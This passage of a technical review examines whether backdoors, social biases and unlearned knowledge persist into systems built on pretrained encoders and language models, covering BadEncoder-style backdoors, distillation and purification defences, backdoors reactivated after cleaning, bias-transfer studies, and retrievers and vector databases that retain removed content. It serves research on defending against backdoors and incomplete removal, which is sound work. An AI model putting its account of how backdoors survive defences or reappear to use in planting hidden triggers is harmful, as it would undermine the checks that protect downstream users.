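| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 10.4 | 99.7 | 76.1 | 76.2 |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | 1.7 | 95.0 | 76.1 | 76.6 |
| STL-10 | SVHN | 46.1 | 97.6 | 55.4 | 65.6 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 12.3 | 98.5 | 86.8 | 86.6 |

The clean encoder's rate is high on SVHN because the target, the digit one, is the most common class. Accuracy on SVHN was also about ten points higher with the backdoored encoder. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training needed to plant the backdoor improved the features for these images. The two encoders therefore differ in more than the backdoor, and a stricter control would give the clean encoder the same amount of extra training.

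The attack also worked on encoders released by Google and OpenAI, the latter being CLIP. Across three tasks, attack success rates were 98.9% to nearly 100% for classifiers trained on the backdoored encoders, compared with 5.4% to 32.3% for those trained on the clean versions.

### Frozen layers, new classes and clean data

These classifiers all used frozen features. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) compared that with training the whole model, using an STL-10 classifier built on a CIFAR-10 encoder with the BadEncoder backdoor. Training only the new classifier left the backdoor's success rate at 99.8%, while training all layers for one pass over the data reduced it to 12.7%. Using the table's 10.4% as the clean baseline, excess recovery was about 0.03.

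That is encouraging for teams that fine-tune the whole model, but many can't. Zhang and colleagues point out that people often reuse an encoder because they lack the memory to train all of it.

Inheritance also depends on whether the downstream classifier recognises the target class. Jia and colleagues tried three pictures of trucks as the example that images with the trigger should resemble. The success rate was 99.73% with the first picture, but 11.64% and 0.23% with the other two, because the downstream classifier didn't recognise those as trucks. The 0.23% rate is far below the 10.38% for a clean classifier, so the trigger was still changing the predictions, probably by sending the images to a different class.

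For a CIFAR-10 classifier on a frozen STL-10 encoder, Jia and colleagues report a backdoor success rate of 98.51%, while Sha and colleagues report 0.2%. The second rate is so far below the clean baseline that a misclassified target picture seems a more likely explanation than a missing backdoor. Evaluators should therefore check whether the trigger changes predictions at all, as well as whether it produces the intended class.

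When the new task doesn't include the target class, the trigger can still push images into some other class. Sha and colleagues planted a BadNets backdoor in a CIFAR-100 classifier and fine-tuned the whole model on CIFAR-10. Over 100 passes, the share of images with the trigger that landed in one class fell from 94.5% to 22.1%. It would be roughly 10% if the trigger had no effect. When the task and classes stayed the same, ordinary fine-tuning could fail to remove a backdoor. After 100 passes over clean CIFAR-10 images, a backdoor named Blended still had a success rate of 97.8%. The two results come from different backdoors, so the change of classes may not explain the whole difference.

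With a small learning rate, the backdoor's success rates stayed high after 100 passes. A learning rate of 0.1 removed the backdoor within one pass but lowered clean accuracy. This is at least consistent with Luo and colleagues' finding that the decay of unused features is very sensitive to the learning rate. Clean images never contain the trigger, so nothing in the training data directly corrects the model's response to it.

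Sha and colleagues therefore alternated large and small learning rates. With 20% of the clean training data, this cut the Blended rate on CIFAR-10 to 4.4%, but with 10% of the data the rate was still 95.4%. A higher peak learning rate made up for the shortage of data, reducing the rate on CIFAR-100 from 98.8% to 0.4%. However, it also lowered the CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%.

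### Distilling a clean encoder from a backdoored one

Lee and colleagues found that a student with random starting weights relearned removed content much more slowly than one that started from the original weights. Han, Song and colleagues ran a similar comparison with backdoors in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024). They used two attacks, BadEncoder and BASSL, the second of which only adds images to the pretraining data. They fine-tuned the backdoored encoder on clean images to make a teacher, then used 5% of the clean pretraining data to train a student to match the teacher's layers.

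The students started from the backdoored weights, from random weights, or from random weights after a short "warm-up" on the clean images. The table gives percentages averaged over classifiers for GTSRB, SVHN and STL-10.

| Encoder | BadEncoder success | BadEncoder accuracy | BASSL success | BASSL accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no defence | 99.2 | 75.9 | 62.0 | 72.8 |
| Fine-tuned teacher | 21.6 | 68.0 | 13.9 | 69.8 |
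| Student from backdoored weights | 27.5 | 69.6 | 9.3 | 70.7 |
| Student from random weights | 17.5 | 70.2 | 5.9 | 69.5 |
| Student after warm-up | 15.3 | 68.8 | 8.9 | 70.2 |

According to the paper's summary, distillation reduced the attack success rate from 80.87% to 27.51% and accuracy by 6.35 points. However, 80.87% is the average for both attacks, while 27.51% is for BadEncoder alone. BadEncoder's success rate started at 99.2%, so it fell by more than the summary suggests.

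With BadEncoder, the backdoor succeeded more often in the student that started from the backdoored weights than in its teacher on all three tasks, which fits Lee and colleagues' result. With BASSL, the backdoor succeeded less often in the same kind of student than in its teacher, so the pattern isn't universal.

The study doesn't report a clean encoder's success rate. But its figures for the undefended BadEncoder models are identical to those of Jia and colleagues, whose clean baselines are therefore a reasonable substitute. Excess recovery is in brackets:

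| New task | No defence | Clean encoder | Student from backdoored weights | Student from random weights | Student after warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 98.6 | 2.8 | 6.4 (0.04) | 5.6 (0.03) | 5.1 (0.02) |
| SVHN | 99.1 | 37.5 | 51.7 (0.23) | 35.0 (−0.04) | 28.5 (−0.15) |
| STL-10 | 99.7 | 10.4 | 24.4 (0.16) | 11.9 (0.02) | 12.2 (0.02) |

Both kinds of student that started from random weights scored close to the clean encoder. Their averages were still 15 to 17%, but a clean classifier would score most of that too. The student that started from the backdoored weights kept part of the backdoor on two of the three tasks.

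Three pairs of results for different teacher-student combinations in this study match to two decimal places in both accuracy and success rate. This suggests copying errors, so small differences in the study's results deserve some caution.

A random start also makes the student depend heavily on its teacher. When Han and colleagues made the teacher by pruning neurons instead of by simple fine-tuning, the random-start student reached only 32.7% accuracy on GTSRB, compared with 70.6% for the student that had a warm-up. The random-start student had 5% of the pretraining images, whereas Lee and colleagues could distil small models on much of the original corpus.

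Distillation had mixed results against newer attacks. It reduced the success rate of DRUPE from 76.7% to 11.4%, but reduced that of BLTO only from 52.5% to 41.0%. BLTO adjusts the trigger and the features together, and Han and colleagues think this mixes the backdoor with features the encoder needs for ordinary images.

Whether a student inherits a backdoor depends largely on what it copies from its teacher. Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe MIMIC in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*. The method trains a randomly initialised student directly on the backdoored encoder, without cleaning the teacher first. The student learns to match the teacher's final features on clean images and, at each layer, to respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher. Across six combinations of encoder and task, MIMIC reduced the BadEncoder attack's average success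 rate from 97.67% to 8.14%. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 76.30% to 76.77%, but only because gains on SVHN outweighed losses of two to four points on the other tasks.

Without the layer-by-layer matching, the student's success rate was 69.04%. The student started from random weights and trained on clean images, yet it acquired most of the backdoor by copying the teacher's features. Dubiński and colleagues also passed their backdoor through number lists to students whose data never contained the trigger. A random start therefore gives limited protection if the teacher still has the behaviour and the student copies its features.

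### A defence for teams that reuse encoders

Zhang and colleagues tested distillation again in 2025, alongside their own defence, T-Core. T-Core first picks training images that are very likely to be clean. It then lowers the model's accuracy on the new task and finds which channels (units that each compute one feature across the image) do most to restore accuracy on the clean images. It keeps about 90% of the channels, resets the others to random values and trains them along with the new classifier.

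These are averages over twelve combinations of encoder, attack and task, using BadEncoder and DRUPE:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 95.2% |
| Distillation | 57.8% | 11.7% |
| T-Core, training the classifier only | 62.4% | 2.6% |
| T-Core, also training the reset channels | 83.8% | 1.9% |

The full version's accuracy isn't directly comparable with the others, because training the reset channels adapts the encoder to the new task. The classifier-only version is a fairer comparison, and it still beats distillation on both measures. Distillation also did much worse than its average in one case, leaving a DRUPE encoder with a 57.7% attack success rate on SVHN.

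Unlike Lee and colleagues' UNDO, T-Core damages only a small share of the channels, but it chooses them because they are less useful to the new task, not because they carry the backdoor.

A user can also leave the backdoor in place and screen the inputs. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) trains a decoder to reconstruct an image from its embedding and a few small patches. If a picture of a cat has the embedding of an airplane, the reconstruction won't look like the original, and the detector can flag the input. Anyone who reuses the encoder without the detector still inherits the backdoor.

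### Backdoors that return after purification

A low success rate after a defence, like a low WMDP score after unlearning, may not survive further training.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) planted four kinds of backdoor in image classifiers. They then cleaned the models with five published defences, which reduced the backdoors' success rates to very low levels. Finally, they retrained each model for five passes over 1,000 images. A few of these images had the trigger and the attacker's label, fewer than 1% as many as in the original training.

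All five kinds of cleaned model quickly regained the backdoor. Its average success rate recovered to about 82% in models cleaned with ANP, a pruning method, and 85% in those cleaned with FST, a fine-tuning method. The rate stayed low in models that had never had the backdoor but were given the same retraining, so the cleaned models must have retained something that made the backdoor easy to relearn. Sha and colleagues had seen a weaker effect with a larger share of triggered images. A fine-tuned model regained a BadNets backdoor in two passes through the data, while a model that had never had it needed seven to learn it.

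This is relearning from examples of the removed behaviour. Neither experiment tests whether the backdoor returns after a cleaned model is retrained on only harmless images, which would be closer to the veterinary team's situation.

One method, "exact purification", withstood retraining. The defender knows the trigger and trains the model on images that contain it, with their correct labels. For one network on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 99.09% to 1.34%, and retraining raised it only to 2.22%. At least under this test, the defender can therefore keep the original weights, rather than train a new student, without the backdoor coming back easily.

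To explain the difference, Min and colleagues tested weighted averages of the backdoored and cleaned models' parameters, much as Siddiqui and colleagues did for unlearning. With most of the defences, the backdoor's success rate rose above 20% once the backdoored model's share of the average passed half. After exact purification, it stayed at 2% or less until that share passed 80%. Merging a cleaned model with its original therefore risks restoring the backdoor, just as it risks restoring unlearned content.

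The same paper proposes a defence, PAM, based on this result. At each training step, PAM calculates the correction for a model slightly closer to the backdoored one, then applies it to the current model. This pushes the final weights further from the backdoored ones. PAM uses an estimate of the trigger, so it doesn't need the real one. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the backdoor's success rate was 2.24% after PAM and 4.55% after retraining, and clean accuracy was about two points lower than the original model's. On Tiny-ImageNet, the average success rate rose from 1.56% after PAM to 7.48% after retraining.

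Small changes to images that already contained the trigger could also reactivate backdoors, without any change to the cleaned models' weights. Success rates rose by 66.13% on average, while clean models hardly responded. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method penalised changes that also worked on an exactly purified model, used as a stand-in for a clean one. Still, changes that worked only on the cleaned models would be hard to find if cleaned and clean models were truly alike.

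Adapters are harder to judge from these experiments because the fall from 99.8% to 12.7% after one pass came from training every layer, and training a small adapter might not have the same effect. If the backdoor is in a shared adapter, cleaning the base model doesn't change the adapter's weights, so the finished system needs its own test for the trigger.

### How backdoors differ from ordinary capabilities

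Attackers often design backdoors to survive reuse. BadEncoder's success rates are close to 100% because it trains the backdoor directly into the features that a new classifier will use. Ordinary capabilities, such as a base model's knowledge of virology, aren't deliberately built into the features this way, so these rates probably overstate how reliably such capabilities would pass to a downstream system.

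In another respect, backdoors may understate the problem. A response to a white square doesn't help on clean images, so fine-tuning on them doesn't reward preserving or repairing it. But knowledge removed by unlearning can be useful for the new task, as it was for Kim and colleagues' bird classifier, and training on related material might strengthen it.

The two kinds of removal also start from different information. Most backdoor defenders don't know the trigger, whereas a developer who unlearns something has a forget set. In that respect, the developer seems to be in the stronger position of exact purification. But a defender can train the model to give the correct label for an image with a white square, while a question about a removed fact has no such clear target, as Yuan and colleagues pointed out.

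A backdoor usually links one trigger to one response, while a field like biology consists of many connected facts and skills that overlap with permitted knowledge. Distillation also did worst against BLTO, an attack that mixes its backdoor with ordinary features. A removal method that fails on a simple backdoor is unlikely to do better on biology, but success on the backdoor would be much weaker evidence that the method would remove biology knowledge.

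## Bias studies: comparisons across models and direct interventions

Base models learn social biases from ordinary text and photographs, unlike backdoors, which attackers plant on purpose. Nobody can list all the inputs that trigger such a bias, and the data for a downstream task often contain the same bias. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) use the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that a pretrained model's stereotypes carry over to systems fine-tuned from it.

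The weak form of the hypothesis is that the base model's bias makes some difference downstream, and the strong form is that the base model matters more than the fine-tuning data. (Steed and colleagues call a version "weaker" if the base model mostly determines the harm, which is close to what they later test as the strong form.) Neither form implies that reducing a bias upstream will reduce it downstream, because the model may relearn it from the fine-tuning data.

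Testing the hypothesis requires measuring two kinds of bias. Intrinsic bias is bias in the base model itself, measured for instance by comparing the probabilities it gives to "he is a surgeon" and "she is a surgeon". Extrinsic bias is unequal treatment in a downstream task, as when a classifier recognises a larger share of male surgeons than of female ones.

### Word embeddings without a gender direction

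Word embeddings give each word one fixed vector. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied embeddings trained on Google News. Simple arithmetic on these vectors completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen", but also produces the analogy in the paper's title.

They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and found the direction g that best accounts for the differences within the pairs. From each word w that ought to be neutral, they removed the part along g and rescaled the rest to length 1:

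w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

They then adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" to differ only along g, so a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to both.

Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotypes before the change and 6% after it. The embedding's completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality moved by at most 0.4 points.

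Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether debiased word vectors still contained information about gender. They took the 1,000 words most biased towards one gender before debiasing, half female and half male, and grouped their debiased vectors into two clusters without using labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. They ran both tests on a second method, GN-GloVe, which trains an embedding to concentrate gender in its last coordinate and then drops that coordinate. The table gives the percentage of words assigned to the gender they originally leaned towards.

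| Method | Clusters, ordinary embedding | Clusters, debiased | Classifier, ordinary embedding | Classifier, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the gender direction | 99.9 | 92.5 | 98.25 | 88.88 |
| GN-GloVe | 100 | 85.6 | 98.65 | 96.53 |

Removing one direction hardly changes the distances between neutral words. For example, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A linear erasure guarantee wouldn't rule out this result either, since the classifier was nonlinear.

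If we use guessing (50%) in place of the retrained reference, the classifier's excess recovery is 0.81 for the first method and 0.96 for GN-GloVe. Both figures are probably too high, because a classifier could do better than guessing by recognising topics. The female-leaning words include "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the male-leaning ones include "rookie" and "training camp". Even an embedding with no stereotypes would put sports words near each other.

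Gonen and Goldberg warn that a CV classifier could learn to favour men from such leftover cues, but they didn't build one. To find out whether a downstream system uses the cues, researchers have to change the base model and then measure the finished system.

### Reducing bias before fine-tuning

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) ran such experiments on RoBERTa-base, a language model often used for classification. They fine-tuned it on one task with a method that reduces bias, then replaced the head and fine-tuned the whole model on new data without any such method.

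Hate-speech classifiers tend to flag harmless sentences that name a group, such as "I am a Muslim". To discourage this, the first stage penalised the model whenever removing the group's name changed its prediction. The score below takes the absolute difference between the false-positive rate for sentences containing each group name and the overall rate, then adds these differences together, so lower is better. The posts came from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

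| First task and second task | No first stage | First stage, no mitigation | First stage with mitigation | Mitigation in the second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, then other Gab posts | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront, then Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab, then Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The first column makes upstream mitigation look better than it is, because extra training on hate speech lowered the score even without mitigation. Compared with the second column, which is a fairer comparison, mitigation cut the score by 43% when both stages used Gab posts, but by only 13% and 17% when the source of the posts changed. Those two smaller reductions are within the variation between runs. Mitigating the bias directly in the second task worked much better in all three cases.

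The evidence is a little firmer for toxicity classifiers, which often flag harmless tweets in African American English. Mitigation in the first stage raised accuracy on such tweets from 79.0% to 81.2%, with little variation between runs. In a test of which occupation a pronoun refers to, the accuracy gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences was 8.0 points without a first stage, 10.5 with an ordinary first stage and 9.3 with a mitigated one, so the mitigation removed less bias than the first stage had added.

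### When the fine-tuning data teach the bias

Steed and colleagues used the same base model but changed it more drastically. They replaced its weights with random ones, added noise to its word embeddings, or applied SentDebias, which subtracts bias directions from embeddings much as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. They then fine-tuned each version on two tasks, which were identifying which of 28 occupations a person has from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and detecting toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

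For occupations, the upstream changes made almost no difference to bias. After SentDebias, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Even the model with random weights ended up with biases that had a correlation of 0.93 with the pretrained model's across the 28 occupations.

The random-weight model is close to a retrained reference, since it had learned no stereotypes before fine-tuning. If it ends up about as biased as the original, R is close to O, and no upstream removal could have helped much.

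To compare the two sources of bias, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression:

log(TPR for "she" / TPR for "he") = β₀ + β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × share of "she" biographies + controls

TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier recognises. Under the strong form of the hypothesis, β₁ should be larger than β₂. Instead, a reduction in upstream bias as large as the one SentDebias achieved for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% change in the ratio, in the wrong direction. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies was associated with a 6.5% change. In the toxicity task, a one-standard-deviation increase in the base model's negative associations with a group corresponded to a 3.7% higher false-positive rate, while a 10% increase in toxic mentions of the group corresponded to a 6.3% higher rate.

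In the toxicity task, the classifier also clearly inherited bias from the base model when the fine-tuning data contained nothing about the affected groups. Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term, such as "gay", from the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model still showed almost the same pattern of bias as before (a correlation of 0.93), and its classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. The model with random weights lost the pattern (0.09).

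### Biases that survive balanced data

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, instead added a bias upstream and kept it out of the downstream data. They pretrained an image classifier, ResNet-18, to tell old faces from young ones. In the skewed version of the pretraining set, 4,000 of the 5,000 old faces were men and 4,000 of the 5,000 young faces were women. A control version had 2,500 faces for each of the four combinations of age and gender.

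Salman and colleagues then trained both models further on new faces. Even when these faces were evenly balanced by age and gender, the model whose initial training was skewed relied on gender more than the control did, whether they trained only a new head or all the layers. They report most effect sizes in charts rather than as numbers, so it is hard to compare the size of their effects with those in the language studies.

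Some biases arose without anyone deliberately skewing the data. ImageNet has a class for chain-link fences, but CIFAR-10 does not. Models trained on ImageNet associate any chain-like pattern with that class. When Salman and colleagues laid the pattern over CIFAR-10 photographs, the predictions of classifiers built on an ImageNet model shifted heavily towards one class. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch was unaffected, so the sensitivity must have come from the base model.

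Chen and colleagues point out that training doesn't change a weight whose input is always 0, which can help explain this. If no downstream photograph contains a fence pattern, a linear classifier keeps the base model's weight on that pattern however long it trains. The same mechanism that preserves an unlearning edit can therefore also preserve a bias.

### A bias measure that falls while the error gap stays

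Even a successful removal can miss the feature that a downstream classifier uses. Suppose a language model represents a sentence with two features. The first, g, is 1 if the sentence contains "he", −1 if it contains "she" and 0 if it contains neither. The second, p, is 1 if the sentence mentions running a department and 0 otherwise. In this example, 80 of 100 male surgeons and 60 of 100 female surgeons mention running a department in their biographies.

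An upstream test compares the log-probabilities of "he is a surgeon" and "she is a surgeon". If g contributes 0.3g to each, the gap is 0.6. Downstream, a classifier answers "surgeon" when this score is positive:

3g + 2p − 1

The biographies contain no pronouns, so g is 0. The score is 1 for surgeons who mention running a department and −1 for the rest. The classifier recognises 80% of the men and 60% of the women.

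When the developer removes g, the upstream gap falls from 0.6 to 0. But g was already 0 in every biography, so no biography's score changes and the downstream gap is still 20 percentage points.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, found evidence that features like p matter. They largely repeated the experiments of Steed and colleagues with BERT and got similar results. Balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation again did little. They then searched BERT's embeddings for words close to the pronouns and deleted the 75 most relevant from the biographies. This reduced the gap for every occupation when the base model was pretrained.

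### Why the studies disagree

| | Jin and colleagues | Steed and colleagues | Salman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-base | Mainly ResNet-18 |
| Upstream change | Training that reduces a bias | Random weights, noise or subtracted directions | A bias added to the training images |
| Downstream data | Contain their own bias | Contain much the same bias | Balanced, or without the biased feature |
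| Layers trained downstream | Mostly all | All | Head only, or all |
| Outcome | Some of the reduction carried over | Little effect, unless the data left a group out | The bias persisted |

The downstream data probably explain most of the disagreement. A classifier trained on web biographies learns occupational stereotypes whatever model it starts from, but a model can't learn to ignore fences from photographs that contain none. The identity-term experiment supports this explanation, because the base model's influence became clear once Steed and colleagues removed the competing evidence from the data.

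Freezing the features also matters, though its effect varies. Salman and colleagues spread a planted trigger, a yellow square, evenly across the downstream classes so that it no longer predicted the class. Training all the layers on these images removed the bias, but training only a new head left some of it.

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, freezing the debiased model preserved the reduction in bias in only one case. When they moved from Stormfront to Gab, freezing lowered the bias score from 12.2 to 7.8. In the other direction, the score rose from 6.9 to 8.2, and accuracy on African American English fell from 81.2% to 64.8%. They suspect that a head on frozen features relies on simple, misleading cues because it can't learn better ones. General accuracy also fell, so part of the damage may be unrelated to bias.

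The strength of the original bias explains less than it might seem to. Salman and colleagues varied the share of ImageNet dog pictures that had the yellow square. Adding the square to more pictures made the base model more sensitive to it but had no consistent effect on the downstream model. However, the size of an upstream intervention is different from the size of the bias. Training a model against a bias on a related task may change the model in more relevant ways than subtracting a direction from its word embeddings.

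Finally, the studies measure different things. Steed and colleagues compare pronoun probabilities with classification errors, so a weak relationship could mean either that the bias doesn't transfer or that the two measures don't capture the same bias. Jin and colleagues and Salman and colleagues avoid most of this problem by comparing finished systems that differ only in what happened upstream.

### Prompted and adapted language models

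In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave language models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun. They measured how much more often the models chose each occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she", both from plain next-token predictions and with prompts that set out the task. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of biases had a correlation of at least 0.94 in each of four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families.

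Prompting leaves the weights alone and adds no training data, so little could have overwritten the biases. A high correlation also doesn't mean the biases stayed the same size, since the correlation would be 1 even if a prompt halved the bias for every occupation. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a prompt that gave no examples. (The paper prints identical results for two other models with this kind of prompt, which looks like a copying error.) Sivakumar and colleagues say their results establish correlation, not cause.

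Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They applied unlearning to gender stereotypes about money in three language models, using questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan. Ordinary unlearning overcorrected. In Gemma 2, the probability of the stereotyped answer relative to the alternative fell from 0.81 to 0.00, which is a larger bias in the other direction.

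Knowledge about weapons should disappear, but here the two answers should end up equally likely. Their own method, FACU, therefore minimises

−λ₁L_unlearn + λ₂L_learn + λ₃(p_s − p_a)² + λ₄L_norm

The first two terms make the stereotyped answer less likely and its opposite more likely. The third penalises any difference between their probabilities, p_s and p_a, and the last keeps the model close to the original on neutral prompts. The λs set the weight of each term.

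Arzaghi and colleagues then built classifiers for three datasets of records about people, training either a head on frozen features or a LoRA adapter. The table shows the stereotype gap in the base model and, for two of the datasets, the downstream equalised odds score, which measures how much error rates differ between men and women. The task in Adult is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and German Credit concerns loans. Lower is better for both measures.

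| Model | Stereotype gap | Adult, frozen | Adult, LoRA | German Credit, frozen | German Credit, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.312 → 0.291 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.171 → 0.152 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.291 → 0.288 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.094 → 0.141 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
| Phi-3 | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.292 → 0.287 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.097 → 0.082 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

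Across all three datasets and three fairness measures, the gap shrank in 24 of 27 comparisons with frozen features and in 23 of 27 with adapters. The reductions were small. Although the stereotype gap fell by 85 to 93%, average equalised odds on Adult and the third dataset, on employment, fell by only about 5% with frozen features and 8% with adapters. Results on German Credit, a small dataset, were mixed. With a Llama adapter, the downstream gap nearly doubled even though the upstream measure had fallen by almost 90%.

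A plain logistic regression on the same records, with no language model, scored 0.365 on Adult, worse than any of the frozen-feature systems. It isn't a proper reference because its design is different, but it suggests that the records themselves are a large source of the gap. If so, the results fit both Jin and colleagues' finding that some mitigation carries over and Steed and colleagues' finding that the downstream data matter more.

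### Distilled students

*Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) points out that a student's social biases can differ from its teacher's in ways that standard performance scores don't reveal. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), a teacher with a planted bias gave biased answers 69.4% of the time, and the student distilled from it did so 76.9% of the time.

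In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) distilled teachers whose biases had been reduced by a range of methods. They define bias as reliance on shortcuts in a dataset, such as recognising a bird by its background, and measure it as the difference in accuracy between ordinary examples and examples where the shortcut fails. Students were generally more biased than their teachers by this measure, especially when the students were much smaller. A larger teacher didn't reliably produce a less biased student.

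They also trained models of the student's size with the same debiasing methods but no teacher. These had smaller gaps than the distilled students, mainly because distillation had raised accuracy on ordinary examples and left accuracy on the hard ones almost unchanged. The distilled students had therefore gained little robustness from their teachers.

Cheng and colleagues propose, among other remedies, starting the student from the teacher's weights. Their teacher has already learned not to rely on the shortcut, so copying its weights can preserve that learning, along with any bias that the debiasing only hid. This may not conflict with Lee and colleagues' experiments, where students resisted relearning only when they started from random weights, because the nonrandom weights there came from the original model, before any unlearning.

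## Retrieval systems and published derivatives

Bias researchers can build pairs of systems that differ only in the base model, but systems in everyday use rarely come in such pairs. Many everyday systems also retrieve documents, which can reintroduce removed content. In retrieval-augmented generation, a retriever finds the stored documents whose embeddings are nearest to that of the user's question and adds their text to a language model's prompt.

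Removed content can turn up in a retrieval system for three reasons. The retriever may be built from an unlearned language model whose features still hold the content. The search index may date from before the removal. Or the retriever may pass the language model a document that contains what the developer removed. Only the first reason involves leftover features.

### Retrievers built from language models

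Searches found no published test of a retriever built on an unlearned language model. The closest evidence comes from models trained to refuse harmful requests, a form of training that suppresses knowledge but leaves it in the model. *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* (BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy, 2025) tested six published retrievers. Two of them, LLM2Vec and Promptriever, are derived from language models trained this way.

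The team had a language model write a passage answering each of 520 harmful requests and mixed these passages with Wikipedia text. The table shows the percentage of queries for which each retriever ranked the right passage first. The ordinary questions come from Natural Questions, a standard test with harmless answers.

| Retriever | Built on | Harmful requests | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
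| LLM2Vec | Safety-trained language model | 61.4 | 50.9 |
| Promptriever | Safety-trained language model | 49.2 | 50.2 |
| NV-Embed | Other large language model | 59.0 | 59.6 |
| BGE-en-icl | Other large language model | 52.7 | 62.7 |
| Contriever | No large language model | 50.2 | 40.6 |
| DPR | No large language model | 16.0 | 44.5 |

The two retrievers with safety-trained parents averaged 55.3% on harmful requests, and the other two built on large language models averaged 55.9%. BehnamGhader and colleagues conclude that safety training transfers poorly to retrieval. That seems right and is not very surprising, because refusal training teaches a model what to write and a retriever doesn't generate text.

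The result also does not show that a hidden capability came back. Contriever found the right passage half the time without using a large language model, because matching a request to a passage depends mostly on what each is about. Much of the vocabulary in a question about a virus also appears in the paper that answers it, so a retriever built on the unlearned Zephyr could match the two even if the model could not answer the question.

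A fair test would use searches that require the removed knowledge. After unlearning the invented authors in TOFU, for example, a researcher could search by an author's name for a passage that describes that author's life without naming them. Building the same retriever on the original, unlearned and retrained models would give O, U and R.

Work on image models comes a little closer to such a test, because the nearest-neighbour classifier that Kim and colleagues used works like a small search index. *Erase at the Core* applies the same check to a method that mixes the features of forgotten images with those of retained ones at several layers. After the method removed 100 random ImageNet classes, the Information Difference Index was only 0.05, close to the retrained model's 0. But the bird-species score was 45.0%, compared with 43.0% for the original model and 40.9% for the retrained one. Excess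 recovery is 1.9, but the gap between the original and retrained models is only about two points, too small for that figure to be meaningful.

### Indexes that predate the removal

Suppose a company embeds its documents in March and the developer removes a capability from the embedding model in June. The March vectors still encode whatever the original model encoded. The company will probably keep embedding its queries with the March model too, because the new model may map the same text to a different vector. The capability persists in this system because the removal never reached it, not because it returned. For the removal to take effect, the company has to embed its documents again with the new model.

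Deleting a document from the index can leave its vector behind. Many vector databases use HNSW, a graph that links each vector to its near neighbours so that a search can move quickly towards the best match. Removing a vector would break some of those paths, so the database often just marks the vector as deleted and skips it in results.

Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, stored 5,000 Wikipedia extracts in one such database, ChromaDB, deleted 500 of them and then read the index files directly. All 500 vectors were still there. The team ran Vec2Text, a model that generates a text and repeatedly revises it by comparing its embedding with the target. On 98 biographies of living people, Vec2Text recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places from deleted vectors.

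Some of those hits may be guesswork. The team compared them with results from encrypted vectors, from which nobody could recover anything, so the comparison doesn't show how often Vec2Text would name the right place by chance. A stricter check used 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and Vec2Text still identified details from nine of them. On real intensive-care notes, it recovered almost nothing.

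The evidence for the other two databases is weaker. The FAISS index in the experiment has no delete function, so its vectors could hardly have disappeared. The researchers could not extract vectors from Weaviate because of its file format, but its files grew after the deletion, so they inferred that the vectors were still there.

An attacker needs access to the stored files or a backup to do any of this. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the vectors and destroying the key on deletion, which reduced recovery to zero. This works only if the key is unrecoverable, and an ordinary database deletion can leave it readable on the disk.

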